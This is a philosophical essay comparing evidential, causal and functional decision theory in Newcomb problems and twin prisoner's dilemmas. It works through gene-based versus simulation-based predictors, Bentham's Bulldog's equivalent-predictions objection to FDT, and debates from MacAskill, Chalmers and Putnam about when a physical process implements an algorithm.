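EDT may recommend defecting against a twin who is not an exact copy of you. Suppose you have both firmly resolved to cooperate, but each of you has a small, independent chance of pressing the wrong button. If you press "defect", you have most likely slipped, and your twin has almost certainly cooperated. Your resolution screens off your act from hers, so your act gives you no further evidence about what she does, and EDT recommends defecting. An exact copy would have slipped when you did, so your act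 would still be evidence about hers.

The proof requires only that the match be certain, so it doesn't depend on copying. If a gene matched people's choices without exception, however much they knew about themselves and however they deliberated, no tickle could screen it off either. EDT therefore doesn't rule out traits as such. But real traits are much less likely than copies to stay predictive once you have examined yourself, because traits such as height and brain volume leave much of your reasoning undetermined.

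### One prediction for everybody

Neal also describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor doesn't examine you at all. She estimates how many people in your population take one box, then fills everyone's opaque box if it is more than half and nobody's if it is less. You know that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If you think these are equally likely and see yourself as typical, your choice is evidence about the majority:

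P(80% | you take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives a 0.8 probability that most people take both boxes if you do. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, the same as with a personal predictor who was right 80% of the time.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. In the impersonal problem, a two-boxer has a good answer, because everyone in her population found the same thing in the opaque box and she left with $1,000 more than any one-boxer. Neal hopes that people who see this will also two-box when the predictor sorts them into groups.

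An evidentialist can answer by comparing people across populations. Suppose two towns are the same size, 80% of people one-box in the first and 20% in the second, and the boxes are full only in the first. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in the first town. Neal makes a similar observation about prisoner's dilemmas, and replies that you have no control over which group you belong to. That is true, but it is the usual causal argument. The impersonal problem makes the causal structure easier to see, but it gives an evidentialist no new reason to accept that argument.

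Neal thinks ordinary prisoner's dilemmas are like this too. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, face Lewis's payoffs. Insofar as Sue's choice predicts Alice's, it would predict the choice of any other embezzler of the same type equally well. Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's only because it is evidence about how such people choose. If Alice already knew what proportion of them cooperate, her own choice would give her no further evidence about Sue's.

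Alice's own choice is weaker evidence about Sue's the more people Alice has already seen choose. Neal represents her knowledge as if she had watched 2a people in this position, half of whom cooperated. Cooperating then raises her probability that Sue will cooperate by 1/(4a + 2), and defecting lowers it by the same amount. At Lewis's stakes, a shift of 0.0005 is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating, so Alice would need the equivalent of about 1,000 observations before EDT recommended defecting. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, the shift has to exceed 1/3, but it is only 1/6 even if she has seen just two people, so EDT and CDT both recommend defecting against a stranger.

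This comparison doesn't fit an exact twin. Even if you knew that exactly half of all people cooperate, you could still be certain that your twin will do what you do. Neal's argument therefore applies to people who resemble each other as members of a population do, but not to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Neal has another case in which EDT seems to give the wrong answer because of evidence from a shared trait. You are a liberal voter who is both tolerant and conscientious. Most conscientious people are conservative, and you expect them to decide whether to vote in much the way you do, while less conscientious people decide on impulse. Voting would then be evidence of a high conservative turnout, so under EDT you should stay at home. You probably should under CDT too, but only because one vote is unlikely to matter. Neal finds the evidential reason bizarre, and it is hard to imagine anyone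 being persuaded by it.

### Pollock's $500 test

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor that bases its prediction on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. A genetic test can show which variant you have. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that you should take both boxes once you knew your variant, whichever it was. He concluded that you should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste of money.

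Ahmed replied that you face a different problem once you have taken the test, because your choice is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. An evidentialist can consistently one-box before the test and two-box after it. Anyone who insists that this change is irrelevant unless you also learn something about what your act causes is assuming that EDT is false.

Ahmed's reply seems sufficient as a defence, but it raises the question of how much the test is worth under EDT. Neal says that in the version of the smoking lesion problem where the lesion affects decision rules, EDT would seem to recommend paying to find out whether you have the lesion, then smoking whatever the result. He considers this clearly irrational.

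In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on what buying the test indicates about you. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and let t be the probability that the box is full given that you buy the test. One-boxing without the test is worth $900,000. Buying it and then taking both boxes is worth t × $1,000,000 + $500, which is more only if t is above 0.8995. If you think people who buy the test are as likely to have the one-boxing variant as people who one-box, EDT recommends buying it. If you think buyers are equally likely to have either variant, EDT recommends one-boxing without the test. The first recommendation looks odd, because you would be paying for information that couldn't change your choice between the boxes. But buying the test would let you take the extra $1,000 without that choice being evidence that the box is empty.

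These points apply to a copy as much as to a gene. Whatever your twin has done, you would get more by defecting, so Pollock could equally say that you should defect without finding out what your twin did. Anyone who rejects the argument for twins needs another reason to accept it for genes.

### What people choose

Psychologists have tested how people respond to a predictor who uses data about them. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) is mainly about the prisoner's dilemma. Many subjects competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, that if you would prefer one option whatever you learned, you should prefer it before you learn anything. Pollock's argument also relies on this principle.

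After several dozen questions, the 40 subjects faced a Newcomb problem. The experimenters told them that a program developed at MIT had been analysing their choices and had predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of the people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. On these figures, taking only Box B has an evidential value of 230 points, and taking both has an evidential value of 62.5. Twenty-six people (65%) took only Box B.

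No such program existed. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, but Neal points out that they chose it using those same 40 people's answers, so it would probably do worse with others. He also notes that the points were worth only about a dollar, that nobody spent long on the question, and that the experiment didn't show whether subjects thought the program's record applied to them.

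Shafir and Tversky attribute the result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something even though they don't really believe they can. Neal suspects the same of one-boxers in general. He thinks it is easy to see why you should smoke when the only question is whether you have a lesion, but harder to see why you should two-box when countless unknown influences might connect you to the predictor's data.

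More recent results suggest that the wording matters a great deal. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments with a predicting machine that had never been wrong. In the first, 84.8% of the 99 people whose answers counted chose the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, 66.3% of 92 chose the equivalent of two-boxing. The second group was also told that the machine collected information about people before the show, and had to answer four comprehension questions instead of two, which made them think about what would happen if the machine was wrong. The researchers suspect that the questions mattered more, since Shafir and Tversky had also described a method based on data and still found a majority of one-boxers. But the researchers recruited the two groups through different websites and had to exclude about 70% of participants each time.

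These experiments can show how people choose and how easily a different presentation changes their minds, but not which choice is rational. Someone who takes Box B because 230 is more than 62.5 may be applying EDT without any magical belief, and calling her confused presupposes that EDT is wrong. None of the experiments compared a trait-based predictor with an equally reliable simulation, so they don't show whether people care about that difference.

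### A gene for two-boxing

Caspar Oesterheld's forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which most two-boxers have a certain gene and one-boxers don't. The predictor, Omega, looks at your DNA and puts the million in the opaque box only if you lack the gene. Oesterheld guessed that most LessWrong readers would take one box. But the problem has the same causal diagram as the smoking lesion, with the gene in place of the lesion and the empty box in place of the cancer. He asked why Omega's involvement should matter if all it does is pay people according to their genes.

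Oesterheld suspected that people add an unstated assumption to the medical cases, which is that a gene for smoking produces a craving they could notice and discount. It is less clear how a gene for two-boxing would work. It might make certain arguments about decision theory seem persuasive, and then there would be nothing obvious to notice.

One commenter suggested that the study linking the gene to people's choices has the role a simulation usually has. If its subjects knew what you know and reasoned as you do, observing their choices is rather like running many rough copies of you. If they chose on impulse or had never heard of the gene, their choices are little evidence of how someone who has thought the problem through would choose.

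Another commenter thought the right choice depended on how Omega had picked the gene. Suppose Omega picked one at random, and it happened to be more common among two-boxers. If everyone who reasons like you took one box, the same number of boxes would be full, and each of you would have given up $1,000. But if Omega looked for the gene most common among two-boxers, and people who reason like you two-box, their choices may help determine which gene that is, and it may be one you share.

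By contrast, *Did EDT get it right all along?* defends one-boxing in medical Newcomb problems generally, while acknowledging that most people on LessWrong, including Yudkowsky, seem to disagree. The second commenter's distinction lets us treat some genes, but not all, like simulations. It also complicates the case of Neal's predictor, who never models your reasoning but learned her groups' habits by watching people reason about the same boxes. If many people in your group follow the same decision procedure as you, its output helped determine the group's record and therefore her forecast, so even FDT may give you a reason to take one box.

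## Two predictors that always agree

Oesterheld's Omega could predict your choice by reading your DNA or by simulating you. The two methods may be right about different people or at different rates, and either difference could be a reason to choose differently depending on the method. In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published an example with neither difference, in the same essay that uses the Bomb case against FDT. If you should still choose differently in this example, the reason must be how the predictor reaches her answer.

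### A gene test and a simulation

Suppose a gene goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time, though two-boxing doesn't cause the gene. The transparent box holds $1,000. In the first case, the predictor tests you for the gene and puts $3,000 in the opaque box if you lack it, or nothing if you have it. In the second, she simulates you and puts in $3,000 if the simulation takes only the opaque box, or nothing if it takes both.

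The simulation is also right 99.9% of the time, and it is wrong about exactly the people whose choices don't fit their genes. The two methods therefore make the same prediction about every player.

Suppose the 99.9% figure applies to you and holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. EDT then gives the same values in both cases:

- One-boxing: 0.999 × $3,000 = $2,997
- Two-boxing: 0.001 × $3,000 + $1,000 = $1,003

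EDT recommends one-boxing, which it calculates to be worth $1,994 more in expectation than two-boxing. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 2/3, and the accuracy here is far higher. CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, because it calculates that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, provided you know that you are the person with the boxes.

FDT recommends one-boxing against the simulation and two-boxing against the gene test. The simulation's prediction depends on the output of your decision function, so FDT uses the same figures as EDT, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,994. The gene doesn't depend on that output, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000, as it does under CDT.

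The simulation argument also distinguishes the two cases. If you think there is a one-half chance that you are the simulation, and you care about the original's winnings, CDT values one-boxing at 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $1,000 more than two-boxing. This argument doesn't apply to the gene test, which doesn't simulate you.

| | Gene test | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box, by $1,994 | One box, by $1,994 |
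| CDT, if you know you are the original | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| CDT, if you are equally likely to be the simulation | Both boxes, by $1,000 | One box, by $1,000 |
| FDT | Both boxes, by $1,000 | One box, by $1,994 |

Bentham's Bulldog thinks FDT has no clear answer when a simulation is inexact. The example, which is aimed only at FDT, is meant to show a further problem that would remain even if FDT's defenders could say when an inexact simulation depends on your decision function. Its defenders do seem to want FDT to recommend one-boxing here, since Levinstein and Soares were willing to count a close approximation of the agent's algorithm.

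### The principle and its two supports

Bentham's Bulldog thinks FDT's pair of answers is very implausible because it violates a principle called "equivalent predictions". According to this principle, if two methods always give the same predictions, your choice in Newcomb's problem shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used.

Bentham's Bulldog finds this principle obvious and gives two reasons for it. One is that if you know what either method predicted, you also know what the other predicted, so it surely can't matter which one the predictor acted on.

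The second reason is a thought experiment. Suppose the predictor uses both methods, and each sends a signal to the machine that fills the opaque box. The machine acts on whichever signal arrives first. Since the signals always match, their order doesn't affect how much money is in the box, so it shouldn't affect your choice.

This argument appears in the EA Forum version of the essay (the EA Forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement). The Substack and LessWrong versions no longer contain it, although readers' comments on both sites still discuss it and the Substack summary still lists its conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledged a correction about whether Levinstein accepts FDT, but did not explain the difference between the versions in any of the three.

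EDT satisfies the principle. If you are certain that the two predictions are the same, then the probability that the box is full given that you one-box must be the same for both methods, and so must the probability given that you two-box. This holds even if you learn more about yourself. In this case, you could infer from a genetic test what the simulation did, so once you had taken the test, EDT would recommend two-boxing against both predictors.

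The first reason is less effective against FDT, because FDT's defenders don't accept that the method stops mattering once you know the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and you can see $3,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. As Bentham's Bulldog points out elsewhere in the essay, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if the predictor simulated you and taking both boxes if she tested your genes. Someone who finds this absurd already has a reason to reject FDT without the pair of predictors.

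### A race between two signals

The signal race makes FDT's position look stranger. Let q be the probability that the simulation's signal arrives first. When it does, FDT values one-boxing at $1,994 more than two-boxing. When the gene test's signal arrives first, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. The overall advantage of one-boxing, in dollars, is therefore

1,994q − 1,000(1 − q) = 2,994q − 1,000

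This is positive when q is above about 0.334. If the signals are equally likely to win, FDT recommends one-boxing by $497. If the simulation's signal wins only 30% of the time, FDT recommends two-boxing by about $102. Lengthening the cable from the simulator could therefore change FDT's recommendation, even though every player would find the same amount of money in the box.

FDT can recommend paying to find out which signal arrived first. Suppose q is one half, and you (and the simulation of you) can learn the order before choosing. You would then one-box if the simulation's signal arrived first and two-box if the gene test's did. Without the information, you would one-box in both cases and give up $1,000 half the time, when the gene test's signal arrived first. Under FDT, the information is therefore worth $500.

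The simulation argument has nearly the same threshold. Suppose you are equally likely to be the original or the simulation. One-boxing loses $1,000 if you are the original and gains $3,000 if you are the simulation and your signal arrives first. The expected gain is ½ × (3,000q − 1,000), which is positive when q is above 1/3. The race is therefore as much of a problem for a causal decision theorist who accepts the simulation argument as for someone who accepts FDT.

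### Every player or every choice

Two clocks may have shown the same time every day for a year, but if you turn back the hands of one, the other won't change. Their past agreement doesn't mean they would still agree if you altered one of them.

The word "always" in the principle is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the methods make the same prediction about everyone who actually plays, or that they would make the same prediction about you whichever choice you made. In the example, the methods clearly agree about every player, but whether they would agree whichever choice you made depends on how the simulation works.

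Suppose the simulation follows your decision, as a good simulation should. Your winnings would then be:

| | Gene test | Simulation that follows your decision |
|---|---|---|
| You lack the gene and take one box | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| You lack the gene and take both | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| You have the gene and take one box | $0 | $3,000 |
| You have the gene and take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nearly everyone either lacks the gene and takes one box or has it and takes both, and wins the same amount with either predictor. The amounts differ only for someone who breaks this pattern. If you lack the gene, FDT has to compare taking one box with taking both, and the two predictors would make different predictions if you took both.

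The same is true of the race. If you lack the gene and decide to take one box, the machine receives two signals to fill the opaque box, so their order makes no difference. If you had decided to take both boxes, the simulation would have sent a signal to leave the opaque box empty, while the gene test would still have sent one to put in $3,000. The order would then have determined whether you got the $3,000.

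On another reading, the two methods also agree for every choice you could make. You can't change your genes by choosing, so the gene test makes the same prediction whatever you choose. A simulation that agrees with it for both choices must do the same, so it no longer tracks your choice and only tests for the gene. FDT recommends two-boxing against such a simulation, as it does against the gene test, so it obeys the principle on this reading.

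The two predictors could also agree whatever you chose if the gene somehow varied with your decision function's output. FDT would then recommend one-boxing against both methods. But in the example, the gene merely correlates with the choice, and nothing suggests that it varies with the function's output.

FDT therefore violates the principle only if "always" means "for everyone who plays". But if "always" means only that, causal decision theorists should also hesitate to accept the two reasons for the principle.

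The reason is easier to see if a camera replaces the simulation. The camera records which boxes you take, and a machine then fills or empties the opaque box before you open it. So far, the gene test's result has matched the camera's for every player. Someone who knew the gene test's result could therefore have worked out what the camera would record, and which signal reached the machine first never affected anyone's winnings.

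Even so, CDT recommends one-boxing against the camera, because that causes you to get $3,000 instead of $1,000, and two-boxing against the gene test, because that gets you an extra $1,000. If the camera's signal wins the race with probability q, CDT recommends one-boxing when 3,000q is more than 1,000, or q is above 1/3. This is almost exactly FDT's threshold for the simulation, and few people would think it a reason to give up CDT.

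Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks CDT is probably correct, can answer that the camera isn't a predictor and that the principle only concerns Newcomb's problem, where your choice doesn't affect the prediction. That is fair, but neither of the two reasons for the principle involves causation, so they apply equally to the camera and the simulation. To accept them for the simulation but not for the camera, you must also assume that only causal dependence can make the order of the signals matter, which defenders of FDT deny.

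If the gene test and the camera are certain to agree about you, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one-boxing against both. Agreement about actual players is enough for EDT because it uses only the probabilities of what will happen given each act. The principle therefore describes well how EDT treats predictors, but it isn't a neutral basis for criticising FDT.

### Accepting the difference, or denying it

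One way to defend FDT is to accept that you should choose differently against the two predictors. MacAskill gives an example in which Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and Omega predicts your choice from your nationality. In response, the forum post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* recommends two-boxing against this predictor and one-boxing if Omega runs your algorithm, by the same reasoning that Levinstein and Soares applied to eye colour.

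Several readers of Bentham's Bulldog's essay gave a different defence, arguing that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, so the example isn't a counterexample. Their argument relies on the simulation being wrong about exactly those people whose gene doesn't match their choice. If you have the gene and take one box, your gene doesn't match your choice, so the simulation must have wrongly predicted two-boxing. If you have the gene and take both boxes, the simulation correctly predicted two-boxing. Similarly, it always predicts one-boxing for people who lack the gene. An FDT agent should therefore conclude that the prediction depends only on the gene.

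This reasoning is valid if the description of the errors covers every choice you could make, but not if it covers only the people who have played. Suppose you lack the gene and are going to one-box, and you ask what would have happened if your decision function had output "two boxes". Either the simulation would still have predicted one-boxing and agreed with the gene test, even though you would have two-boxed, or it would have followed your decision and disagreed with the gene test. The readers accept the first possibility, while the other defence relies on the second.

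Which of these is right depends on why the two methods make the same errors. If a million people played and the methods made mistakes independently, you would expect both to be wrong about only one person, and to disagree about 1,998. Instead, both are wrong about the same 1,000 people and they never disagree. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so there is probably some explanation.

Perhaps the programmers couldn't model all of a player's reasoning and used her gene to fill in the rest. If so, the simulation may have taken both boxes whenever the player had the gene, however she reasoned. The readers would then be right, because her decision function's output would make no difference to the prediction.

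The errors might instead come from slips. Suppose everyone with the gene decides to take both boxes and everyone without it decides to take one, but one person in a thousand then presses the wrong button. The gene test and the simulation both predict what people decide, so both are wrong about the people who slip, even though the simulation follows their reasoning perfectly.

FDT still recommends one-boxing against this second simulation. If your decision function outputs "one box", the opaque box is full, and you get $3,000 unless you slip, in which case you get $4,000. The expected payoff is $3,001. If the output is "two boxes", the opaque box is empty and the expected payoff is $999. FDT recommends two-boxing against the gene test, so its two answers still differ.

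Bentham's Bulldog's description of the example doesn't settle which kind of simulation the predictor uses, but an experiment might. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to the essay, recommends randomised trials to check whether a predictor is relying on a superficial correlation. The reply defends a version of FDT that one-boxes against a simulator and two-boxes against the gene test.

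Suppose you randomly gave each volunteer a persuasive argument for either one-boxing or two-boxing before the predictor made its prediction. If the arguments persuaded everyone, the gene test would be right only about half the time. A simulation that followed people's reasoning would still be right nearly always, while one that relied on the gene would do no better than the gene test. The trial would therefore show a difference between the gene test and the simulation of reasoning, even if they had agreed about every player until then.

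### What two-boxing in both cases costs FDT

If FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, you have to know what the predictor's errors depend on, as well as that she simulates you and is right 99.9% of the time. Two simulations could have the same accuracy and make mistakes about the same people, yet FDT would recommend two-boxing against the one that fills gaps with your gene and one-boxing against the one that fails only when you slip. EDT would recommend one-boxing against both without this information, as long as the 99.9% figure applied to you given either act.

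The readers' reply also can't rest on agreement alone. Any simulation has to start from information about you, such as a scan of your brain, which the predictor collects before you choose. If the simulation is deterministic, the scan determines its output. Your choice can't alter the scan, just as it can't alter your genes. If perfect agreement with a fixed fact were enough to show that a prediction doesn't depend on your decision, FDT would have to recommend two-boxing against every simulating predictor.

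A defender of FDT can answer that the scan records the procedure you use to decide, so if that procedure had given a different output, the simulation built from the scan would have too. The gene only tends to go with one procedure or the other. This seems the right distinction for FDT to draw, but the defender is no longer inferring the lack of dependence from the agreement. She has to say what each prediction would have been if the output had been different, and then decide whether the agreement with the gene would still hold under that supposition.

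The predictor's genetic test is itself an algorithm, which takes your DNA as input and outputs a prediction, so it doesn't help to point out that a simulation is an algorithm and a gene isn't. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about the smoking lesion. Suppose the lesion does nothing by itself, but an algorithm checks whether you have it and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your decision would then be correlated with the output of another algorithm, but FDT isn't supposed to recommend giving up smoking for that reason.

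An FDT agent who two-boxes against the simulation will also usually win less than a one-boxer. If the 99.9% figure holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxers will win $2,997 on average in both cases, and two-boxers will win $1,003. This is a problem for FDT's defenders, who often recommend the theory because its followers do well in Newcomb's problem.

She can reply that her gene is responsible for the difference. Among people without the gene, two-boxers get $4,000 and one-boxers get $3,000. Among people with it, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. This reply is reasonable, but causal decision theorists give the same one when asked why they aren't rich. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint about the smoking lesion, where EDT's followers are healthier on average because people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT. If FDT's defenders dismiss that comparison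 because the lesion explains it, they need to explain why Newcomb's problem is different before treating average winnings as decisive there.

FDT's defenders could avoid these difficulties by one-boxing in both cases. To evaluate an output, you could ask how much money you would expect to have if you learned that your decision function gave it. Learning that it outputs "one box" would make you 99.9% sure that you lack the gene, so one-boxing would be worth $2,997 against either predictor. This method doesn't require you to suppose that the function gives an output it can't give, and it satisfies the principle even if the methods agree only about actual players.

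However, Bentham's Bulldog argues that this change would turn FDT into updateless EDT, which recommends whatever you would have expected to be best before you learned anything about your situation. FDT would then also advise against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares designed it partly to avoid. To prevent this, they need a way to ignore a correlation with the gene or the lesion while still counting the link to a simulation.

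They rely on the graph of subjunctive dependence for this, but they have no general method for drawing it. In October 2026, jessicata argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the difficulty is philosophical as well as technical. jessicata doesn't think there is an answer to what would follow if a program gave a different output.

In the gene example, a defender of FDT must say whether a simulation that has always agreed with your gene would still have agreed with it if your decision function had output something else. This is fairly easy if you know how the programmers built the simulation and can see which of its steps follow your reasoning. If you know only its record, you can't tell whether FDT recommends one-boxing or two-boxing, however many players that record includes.

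## When two processes run the same algorithm

Even if you know how programmers built a simulation, you can work out what FDT recommends only if there is a fact about whether the simulation computes what you compute. William MacAskill doubts that there is. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he argues that a physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs, and that we choose the interpretation. If he is right, FDT has no settled recommendation even against a predictor who has simulated every detail of your brain.

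### Two calculators

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one. The foreign calculator is identical except that it shows a minus sign when you would expect none, and none when you would expect one. For 2 + 2, it shows −4 instead of 4.

Whether the foreign calculator runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on what its minus sign means there. If the sign means that a number is negative, the calculator finds the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there write −4 for the number we write as 4, the calculators differ only in notation. The foreign calculator's circuits are the same under either interpretation, so MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, with no deeper fact about whether their algorithms match. He thinks the same is true of you and the predictor's computer. FDT would then recommend one-boxing on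 one interpretation of the computer's output and two-boxing on another.

Heighn, who wrote *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the calculators run different algorithms whatever the sign means. But both compute the same sum before the foreign one takes an extra step, and FDT needs only the shared part. One reader asked why we shouldn't say instead that the ordinary calculator finds the foreign answer and then changes the sign. Another answered that either description works, because the outputs vary together and FDT doesn't require either to come first.

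This answer seems good enough, and it works for the predictor too. Suppose her simulation ends by lighting a red or green lamp, and a machine fills the opaque box if the lamp is green. If the green lamp lights when the simulation takes one box, FDT recommends one-boxing. If the wires are crossed, so that the green lamp lights when the simulation takes both boxes, FDT recommends two-boxing, and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. You need to know how the lamps are wired, but not whether anyone takes green to mean "one box".

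MacAskill's other worry, that one physical process may carry out many computations at once, is harder to answer. Most accounts of when a process carries out a computation require a mapping from physical states to the computation's states, and there are usually many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might happen to match your decision procedure. If so, supposing that your procedure gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too, and that change could easily outweigh the thousand dollars. The researcher Abram Demski, who defends a close relative of FDT in the comments on MacAskill's critique, agrees that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account.

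### Four tests

A pair of simple programs can show how much depends on the test for sameness. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is a program called Long. Its inputs are the predictor's accuracy R, the sum s in the transparent box and the sum L that the opaque box may hold. Long calculates R × L and (1 − R) × L + s, and takes one box if the first is larger. The predictor uses a program called Short, which calculates (1 + s/L)/2 and forecasts one-boxing if R is larger. (The machine that fills the box does the opposite of what Short tells it one time in ten, so R is 0.9.)

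At the usual stakes, Long compares $900,000 with $101,000, and Short compares 0.9 with 0.5005. Both output "one box". Simple algebra shows that they also agree at all other stakes.

If two processes run the same algorithm only when their code is identical, Long and Short run different algorithms. But so do Long and a copy of Long with a comment added, so this test is far too strict.

They also fail if "the same algorithm" means the same steps. FDT would then recommend two-boxing against Short, even though Short never mispredicts Long. What counts as a step is also unclear. A computer chip carries out one multiplication as a series of smaller operations, so two machines could take the same steps at one level of description and different steps at another.

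Long and Short pass if the test is whether they compute the same input-output function, which is the test Levinstein and Soares use to define subjunctive dependence. But computers round numbers, and Long and Short round at different points. For some value of R extremely close to the threshold, one might output "one box" and the other "two boxes". Strictly speaking, they would then compute different functions, but it would be odd if that mattered to a choice at R = 0.9.

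We could ignore the irrelevant inputs and require only the same output on this one decision. Long and Short pass again, but so does a program that prints "one box" for every input. Every correct prediction, including one from a gene test, matches the choice it predicts, so this requirement can't distinguish running an algorithm from merely correlating with it.

The table adds a third program, Rough, which forecasts one-boxing whenever R is above 0.6.

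| The predictor's program | Same code as Long? | Same steps? | Same function? | Same output here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long with a comment added | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short | No | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Rough | No | No | No | Yes |

Bentham's Bulldog has a puzzle about sameness that seems to rely on the last column. Someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now defects against you in a prisoner's dilemma. It seems you should defect too. But then you have both made the same choice, so you appear to be running the same algorithm, and FDT recommends cooperating. If you cooperate, your choices differ, so you appear to be running different algorithms and should defect.

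The loop starts only because the puzzle lets your final acts determine whether you and she run the same algorithm. If you both run the same deterministic algorithm on the same inputs and she defects, you will defect too. If chance plays a part, the algorithm you share outputs a probability, and you can learn very little about that probability from a single defection.

### A simulation that is only nearly right

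Most simulations will be more like Rough than like Short. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no recommendation in such cases. A recommendation would depend on whether the predictor's algorithm would have output "two boxes" if yours, impossibly, had done so. When the algorithms are different, nothing seems to determine the answer. The same problem arises with your brother, who thinks somewhat as you do, and with two successive versions of an AI model.

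Long and Rough show what is right about this. As pieces of arithmetic, they are unconnected. If Long had output "two boxes" at R = 0.9, Rough's output would have been the same, because Rough only compares 0.9 with 0.6, and 0.9 is larger whatever Long does with its multiplications.

But we can also consider how Rough was written. If the predictor wrote it after watching Long play at various stakes, she would have written something else had Long usually taken both boxes. If she picked 0.6 at random, she would have written Rough either way. FDT could therefore recommend one-boxing against the first predictor and two-boxing against the second. This is Casper's source-code test. Its answers are sensible, but they depend on how Rough came to resemble Long, not on a comparison of the two functions.

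A defender of FDT could accept both kinds of link, relying on the function when the match is exact and on history when it is approximate. That would cover both the twins who independently came to reason alike and the predictor who studied you. But twins who independently came to reason *almost* alike have neither an exact match nor a shared history, and Bentham's Bulldog's objection seems to me unanswered for them.

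### When a machine implements a computation

Hilary Putnam raised an older form of the worry about the economy in 1988, when he argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. One such automaton alternates between states A and B. Over seven minutes, a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the rest B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

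Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched only a single run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move into a B condition whenever it was in an A condition, however it got there. On a warmer afternoon, the rock might have been in a condition in neither group. It would also have to satisfy any rules of the automaton that a particular run doesn't use.

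This reply is better than checking only whether two processes give the same output on one decision. A program that always prints "one box" matches Long on one run, but it wouldn't have matched Long if the stakes had been different. The reply also doesn't require supposing anything impossible, because the other inputs and physical states could have occurred.

Chalmers then shows that the repair isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever you set it. Different dial settings can then stand for any states of the automaton that the first run left out, so the object will implement every automaton that has no inputs. Most objects contain something that would serve as a clock and a dial.

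Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, therefore uses automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. These requirements are hard to meet by chance. Three components with two possible values each give 8 overall states. Each state can have any of the 8 as its successor, so there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible sets of rules. A system with random transitions would have about one chance in 16.8 million of obeying a given set. For 1,000 components with ten values each, Chalmers puts the chance below one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

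If your decision procedure is anything like as complicated as a human brain, the economy isn't running the same algorithm as you. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay took this view, saying that the economy would need to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain. If it did, the commenter accepted that your choice would influence it.

However, this answer is in tension with something else FDT's defenders want. Soares argued that a predictor needs to share only a small part of you, perhaps a short calculation. The smaller the shared part, the more things will match it by accident. Like a thermostat, Short does little more than compare a number with a threshold.

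The natural solution is to look at the inputs. FDT has you set your procedure's output for a particular input, such as a description of the boxes, and a thermostat never receives one. Chalmers says that restricting how a system's physical inputs and outputs correspond to the automaton's is generally useful. With a strict enough restriction, thermostats and economies no longer count as running the procedure, while Short still does because the predictor gives it R, s and L. FDT's defenders still have to say which correspondences are allowed, but this looks easier than the problem MacAskill raised.

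Chalmers thinks an object can perform more than one computation. The computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time, along with various parts of each. He regards whether an object implements a given computation as an objective matter. On this view, MacAskill's calculators both implement an automaton that adds. The foreign one also implements an automaton that adds and changes the sign, and we don't need to decide which of the two it is "really" doing.

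Others think this concedes too much. Shagrir argues that, on Chalmers's account, a single system could implement several automata at once, each complex enough for a mind. To see how one system can implement several automata, suppose an electronic component has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The component computes "and" if you count medium as low, and "or" if you count medium as high. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, goes further and agrees with MacAskill that implementing a procedure is never an intrinsic property of a physical system, only something an observer ascribes to it.

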